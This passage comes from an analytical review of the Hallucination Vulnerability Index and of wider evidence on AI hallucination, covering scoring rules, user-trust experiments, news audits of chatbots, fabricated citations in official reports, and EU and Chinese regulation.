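
The damping factors rule out the uniform score that Rawte and colleagues promised. Each factor is the average score of all the models, plus or minus the model's rank times the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If three models have initial scores of 30, 40 and 50, the average is 40 and the standard deviation is about 8. If a fourth model joins with a score of 80, the average rises to 50 and the standard deviation to about 19. The factors for the first three models change even though their output is the same.

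The 2023 formula also adds the adjustment factor to a number between 0 and 1. If the average is on the same 0 to 100 scale as the index, the factor will far outweigh that number. The results are then rescaled, so a final score of 46 does not mean that 46 per cent of sentences contain errors. The score could show a model's position within one group of models, but it could not serve as a fixed threshold in a regulation.

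The choice of prompts limits the results too, because a model given only a tweet has to invent details. GPT-2, for example, could not have known about an earthquake in 2023. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model is wrong about established facts, or how well it summarizes a document. The models are also dated. The workshop version of May 2025 ranks the same 15 as the preprint of March 2024, even though automating the index was meant to make updates easy.

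Rawte and colleagues conclude from their ranking that larger models are more susceptible to hallucination, and that large models are particularly prone to it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of replies guide further training. But they write later in the 2023 paper that the relationship between size and hallucination is "not necessarily a direct correlation" and that several other factors seem to be involved. They also say they did not extensively evaluate the pattern they report for human feedback.

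These caveats are justified. The models in the pool trained with human feedback are chiefly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which share a developer and differ from the rest in their data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. The HVI_auto scores don't show a clear benefit from it either. GPT-3.5 ties with LLaMA at 65, while OPT and BLOOM, which are about as large as GPT-3.5 and had no such training, score 53 and 52.

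Model size doesn't explain the scores any better. T5 and Dolly are almost the same size but score 33 and 77. The reported sizes are also unreliable, since Rawte and co-authors list GPT-4 at 170 trillion parameters in 2023 and 1.7 trillion in 2025, and Alpaca at 7 billion and then 65 billion. Their study of image captions found the opposite pattern, with the largest model hallucinating least, but it ranked only three models.

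A ranking also needs evidence that the test can distinguish between models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) screened 56 benchmarks and excluded eight because their rankings were unreliable. Four could no longer distinguish between the models, and in the other four the ranking reflected how well models followed a required output format. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) found that its hallucination test could distinguish between only 3.3 per cent of pairs of models, and concluded that the test did not support individual rankings. Rawte and colleagues report no margins of error or comparable check. The large gap between Falcon and T0 may well be real, but it is unknown whether GPT-4 is truly worse than Alpaca.

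### Reception

Other researchers have cited the index more often than they have examined it. Wang and colleagues describe it in one sentence, as a measure that takes "a spectrum of factors into account". They warn that Rawte and colleagues' benchmark may suffer from human annotation bias, because people score a claim when an automatic search fails to settle it. That description fits the fact-checking method in the 2023 paper better than it fits HILT, but the concern applies at least as strongly to HILT, because people labelled everything in it.

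*HypoTermQA* (2024), a benchmark that tests models with made-up terms, lists HILT among related datasets but gives its size as 7,500 responses instead of 75,000. Hagar and colleagues used the categories but not the index. No outside team appears to have recalculated HVI or applied it to newer models, which may be why the problem with the formula has attracted so little comment.

The clearest sign of commercial interest is *Confronting Hallucination*, a page from Wipro, an Indian technology company. It advertises a white paper that "introduces" HVI as a way for businesses to compare models, together with Factual Entailment and the same orientations, categories and degrees of hallucination. The page is weak evidence of independent adoption because it names no authors, reports no results, and presents the index as Wipro's own proposal without saying how Wipro came by it.

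### Guessing and refusing to answer

Newer rankings put more weight on what a model should do when it is unsure of the answer, which HVI leaves out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks encourage hallucination because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. They propose giving the model a confidence threshold for answering and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a right answer would earn one point and a wrong one would lose nine, so a less confident model would do better to abstain.

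The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and almost never declined. Applying the rules of two newer tests to those figures gives:

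| Scoring rule | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of questions answered correctly | 22 | 24 |
| SimpleQA Verified: average (harmonic mean) of accuracy on all questions and on those attempted | 30 | 24 |
| AA-Omniscience index: percentage right minus percentage wrong | −4 | −51 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate: wrong answers as a percentage of all questions not answered correctly | 33 | 99 |

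o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy than the more cautious model, despite giving almost three times as many false answers. Google's SimpleQA Verified gives the more cautious model a modest advantage. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives it a large one, because a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a right answer adds, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged.

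A model can also do well on one of the two AA-Omniscience measures and badly on the other. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the index despite a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. It answered many questions correctly, but when it didn't, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

Vectara's leaderboard has models summarize documents and uses a detector to look for statements the documents do not support. It separately reports how often each model produced a summary at all. A model with little general knowledge could do well on this leaderboard and badly on AA-Omniscience.

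HVI is biased toward models that refuse to answer, whereas plain accuracy is biased against them. A refusal contains no invented people, places or numbers, so a model that declined every prompt would have no hallucinated sentences and an initial score of 0, the best possible. Reporting how often a model answers, and how often its answers are right, would show that such a model was useless.

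## Evidence from users, deployed systems and regulators

HVI is based on labels of what models wrote, but whether hallucination damages trust or adds to misinformation depends on what people do with the text. Other researchers have studied this through experiments, surveys and audits of public chatbots. Few of them discuss Rawte's work, so their findings are mostly evidence about whether her claims are correct.

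### Lost trust and misplaced trust

Anqi Shao, a communication researcher who completed a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2025, ran the experiment closest to Rawte's first claim. According to the Department of Life Sciences Communication's *LSC Researchers Study User Experience and Public Perceptions of AI* (2026), Shao randomly assigned participants to one of two contested topics, the MMR vaccine or holistic health, and compared four AI behaviors on each, including hallucination and disinformation. Participants rated the accuracy of the AI's responses and their trust in the message and the AI's performance, and reported their attitudes to the topic.

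Hallucination lowered perceived accuracy and trust in the AI's performance, and made attitudes to the topic less favourable. This supports the claim that hallucination undermines trust, at least among people who have just read a false answer. But the department gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it is unclear how much trust fell.

The fall in participants' opinion of the vaccine is also hard to interpret. Some may have trusted the AI too much and believed a false claim about the vaccine. Others may have spotted the error, trusted the AI less and lost patience with the subject.

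Readers notice some falsehoods. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants rated the credibility of an accurate health dialogue at 5.30 on average, a moderately pseudoscientific one at 3.73 and a strongly pseudoscientific one at 3.36. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Trust ratings varied less, and only those for the accurate and moderate versions differed reliably. Readers may therefore react little to the differences in severity that Rawte's scheme records, although the researchers tested pseudoscience rather than a model's accidental errors.

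Other studies found people trusting AI too readily. In *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, 16 of 21 upper secondary students said they at first trusted AI answers because they looked fluent, technical and confident. One would accept an explanation of an unfamiliar physics concept if it used the right terms, having no way to tell if it was wrong. Students more confident in their science knowledge were less inclined to do this. Interviews with 21 students can't show how common the habit is, but they illustrate a real difficulty, since people often ask about things they cannot check.

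People may also act on AI output even when they say they don't trust AI. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes research at the University of California, San Diego, in which people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human one. The AI hallucinated 60 per cent of the time when asked about the products. The article also notes that most Americans say they don't trust AI.

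Lost trust and misplaced trust are opposite harms, and reducing one can worsen the other. For example, a warning that makes people doubt false answers may also make them doubt true ones. PsyPost reports an experiment with 2,159 Americans in which fact checks by ChatGPT could reduce trust in accurate headlines. Rawte and colleagues don't separate the two harms in their claim about trust, but a policymaker would need to know which one to address.

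Use of AI is growing, which suggests that errors are not driving people away. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI rose from 18 to 34 per cent in a year across the countries it surveyed. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent worldwide in the institute's 2026 survey. Of those users, 44 per cent trust AI-generated news, and only 4 per cent regularly click through to the original sources. Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reports even wider use in Britain, based on a survey by the media regulator Ofcom.

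Growing use doesn't necessarily mean growing trust, because people may use a chatbot for its speed and discount what it tells them. But the low click-through rate suggests that few of them check its answers.

AI errors may also reduce trust in news providers. In research the BBC published alongside a 2025 audit, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to summarize accurately. When people saw errors in AI summaries of news, they blamed the news providers as well as the AI developers. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports both the growth of chatbots and a fall in overall trust in news to 37 per cent, the lowest since 2015. This is weak evidence of a link between the two, since only a tenth of people get news from chatbots and trust in news can fall for many other reasons.

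### Whether hallucination is misinformation

*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), an essay in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Hallucination fits that definition, but Shao argues that it needs separate study because it arises differently. Researchers who study human misinformation look for bias, motivated reasoning or a wish to deceive, but a model has no beliefs or aims of that kind.

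Shao explains hallucination with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The layers are the training data, the training process and the checks on output. The data may contain errors or gaps, outsiders can't see how training turns the data into particular answers, and subtle mistakes such as fake citations slip past the checks. The essay opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

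Shao then arranges falsehoods by how much control a person has over them. People have a great deal of control over deliberate deception and very little over hallucination, though a vague prompt can contribute to it. Shao isn't answering Rawte here, but separating propaganda from hallucination this sharply conflicts with the opening of Rawte and colleagues' October 2023 paper, which conflates them. The arrangement also matters in practice because fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy were designed for falsehoods with a human source, and a hallucination often has no identifiable author to challenge.

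The argument separates hallucination from misinformation more clearly by cause than by effect. People also make honest mistakes, which Shao's definition counts as misinformation, and a reader usually can't tell from the text how an error arose. Even the bees story was originally written by a person, as a joke. The essay also classifies hallucination inconsistently, first calling it "a distinct form of misinformation" and then concluding that it is "technically and conceptually different from misinformation".

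Shao accepts that the persuasiveness of hallucination is speculative and needs testing. *When Hallucinations Travel* tests it in two preregistered studies with 295 and 242 participants, who read standardized information about medication and an AI reply containing hallucinations of varying severity, then chose a medication. In the first study, stronger hallucinations changed how participants understood a risk and how they weighed onset against duration. This is the most direct evidence that hallucination can mislead people, because the researchers measured understanding as well as trust, but it concerns a single choice in an artificial setting.

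*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) tested deception on 1,192 Americans, who judged news headlines or trivia and could revise their answers after reading an AI's verdict. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in false claims. The researchers set out to mislead, so accidental errors may well be less persuasive. But the result suggests that giving reasons could make a model's mistakes more harmful.

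### Audits of AI assistants

Audits test the products people use, including any built-in web search, whereas HILT used text that models generated for a dataset. The largest audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, working with the BBC and others. In all, 22 organizations in 18 countries took part. Journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

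*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue, 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports some improvement since the BBC's first round earlier that year.

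The headline figure of 45 per cent is therefore not a hallucination rate. Even the 20 per cent includes outdated information, which Bang and colleagues would not count as hallucination. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they compete with the assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. The findings shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it would help if people outside the industry repeated the study.

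NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeatedly run the same kind of test. According to TechBriefly (2025), NewsGuard puts ten false claims to each chatbot in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to bypass the safeguards. The Decoder reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims almost twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier, while refusals disappeared. The last two rows below are derived from those figures.

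| Outcome (per cent) | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
| Declined to answer | 31 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 65 |
| False claims as a share of questions answered | 26 | 35 |

The chatbots gave more correct answers and more false ones because they stopped declining to answer. But the share of false replies rose even among the questions they answered. In beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots now searching the web and picking up material that propagandists have planted there. If so, many of these errors are faithful reports of bad sources, and a detector that compared the answer with its source would not flag them. The leading questions are closer to Rawte's false prompts, since a chatbot that accepts the premise produces something like a silver lining.

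Results were more favourable a year later. In August 2026 NewsGuard and the American public radio network NPR put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives. AI summaries at the top of search results did so less reliably, but still more often than not. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, emphasizes that the chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines.

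The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions, so they don't show how much chatbots have improved. The comparison with search engines is useful because whether a chatbot leaves people worse informed depends on what they would have read otherwise, as well as on how often it misleads them.

An accurate answer can also mislead. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Counting false people, places and numbers would not detect these failures.

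Companies object that auditors don't always test what the public sees. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found chatbots repeating misinformation, Google replied that the charity had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and said they were "consistently debunked". The objection is reasonable, but Full Fact says it has no way to tell which version of a chatbot people are using in an app. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact had told it about the errors.

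None of these audits measured whether readers believed the answers. A member of the public may or may not notice a citation error that a journalist marks.

### Invented citations in official reports

In several incidents in 2026, false AI output got past the people responsible for checking it. On 10 April South Africa published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. Its bibliography contained fictitious references; according to Scroll.in, a civil rights group counted at least six out of 67. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft later that month. WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026) quotes him as saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy".

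Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) notes that the draft policy would have set up several new AI watchdogs, including a dedicated commission. Hallucination therefore delayed AI regulation, a more literal obstacle to responsible AI than anything Rawte describes. The department's failure to check its references contributed as much to the delay as the model's invention of them.

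In June 2026 the consultancy KPMG had a similar embarrassment. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reported that a KPMG report on AI was full of AI hallucinations, and that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, was warning of a rise in invented citations. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, raises the concern that such errors are entering the permanent body of knowledge, where later writers may rely on them.

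Fake references don't always show that AI was involved. The World Bank removed a report on obesity in South Asia for review after Retraction Watch inquired into at least 14 nonexistent references in it (*World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*), but people can invent or garble references too. These cases are also a skewed sample, because nonexistent references are unusually easy to expose. Anyone can search for them, while a real reference that doesn't support the sentence citing it takes much longer to catch. As with the audits, the cases show that falsehoods were published, not that readers drew false conclusions about AI or obesity from them.

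### How much AI adds to misinformation

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in October 2023, also in the *Misinformation Review*, that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They considered three fears: that AI would produce more misinformation, more convincing misinformation and misinformation tailored to each reader. On quantity, they replied that falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that demand limits their influence, since most people see little misinformation and the minority who want it can already find it. On quality, they pointed out that crude methods such as giving a real photograph a false caption work well enough. On tailoring, they doubted that it made messages much more persuasive, and noted that the messages would still have to reach their targets.

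They were writing mainly about people who use AI to make misleading content, and were not responding to Rawte. Their argument is a strong objection to Rawte and colleagues' warning about fake news, because a larger supply of fake news changes little if demand for it is the limit.

It is weaker against false answers to sincere questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine isn't looking for misinformation, and a false answer reaches them without anyone having to share it. Such answers have become more important as chatbot use has grown since 2023, and the medication experiment shows that they can affect understanding. However, the NPR test suggests that chatbots sometimes correct falsehoods that a search engine would have passed on.

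These findings don't give an estimate of the overall effect. It would be wrong, for instance, to multiply the tenth of people who get news from chatbots by the fifth of answers with major accuracy problems, because the auditors chose the questions. Estimating the overall effect would require tracking what people ask, what they would have read instead and what they believe afterwards.

### What the law requires

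No regulator appears to rank or restrict models by a hallucination score. Xu's (2026) University of Glasgow law thesis, *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle*, compares the EU with China and finds that neither has explicit rules on hallucination. Both deal with it indirectly, through broader duties on data, transparency and oversight. Xu is one of the few legal writers to mention HVI and considers it a promising way for independent parties to compare models, but lists it as a research proposal, not as a tool that regulators use.

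Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a score. It requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which measure they used. The Act sets no minimum figure and leaves the detail to technical standards. Xu suggests that these standards could eventually include agreed tests of how often a model is factually right, but found no finished standard for reducing hallucination. A chatbot that answers general questions about the news would not normally count as high-risk.

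Providers of general-purpose models have different duties under Article 53, which requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Xu reads the article as requiring providers to make outputs as trustworthy as possible, which seems mistaken. Companies may sign the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, concentrates on dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and sets no maximum rate of hallucination.

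Data protection law applies more directly, because it requires personal data to be accurate. In April 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI could not correct it. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. A single false statement about a person could break the law even if the model's average score is excellent. Errors that don't concern people, such as wrong dates in the history of the Eiffel Tower, would not infringe anyone's data rights, however many the model made.

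China's main rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate, but under the final version providers must take effective measures to improve its accuracy and reliability. According to Xu, providers must also work to improve the accuracy of training data, check the quality of its labels, label AI-generated content and handle complaints. They submit models for review before release. Xu notes that little about the results of these reviews is public, so it is hard to know whether they reduce hallucination. The rules on removing content target illegal material, and most hallucinations are false but not illegal.

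### A score or rules for each use

A score-based rule would arguably be harder to satisfy with paperwork than the disclosure duties in the Stanford grading. A published score would also help hospitals and schools that can't run their own tests, and repeated testing would show whether a new version was worse. The EBU (2025) wants continuing independent monitoring of AI assistants for this reason, but it asks regulators to enforce existing laws and does not propose a pass mark.

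The case for regulating by use is that the same error rate can be harmless in short stories but dangerous in medical records, and a single score would average over such differences. Shao favours standards fitted to the risks of each field, and cites evidence that ChatGPT invented only 0.6 per cent of references on scientific topics with broad consensus. Xu likewise argues for letting models generate freely within limits that depend on the context.

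NewsGuard attributes much of the rise in false answers in 2025 to web search, which a test of the model alone would not have included. A score would so be most useful to a regulator if it came from testing the product as people use it, on tasks from the relevant field.

Even then, a score could not replace checking by the people who use the output. A more accurate model might have put fewer fictitious references in South Africa's draft policy, but an official who looked up all 67 references would have found the fictitious ones whichever model was used.
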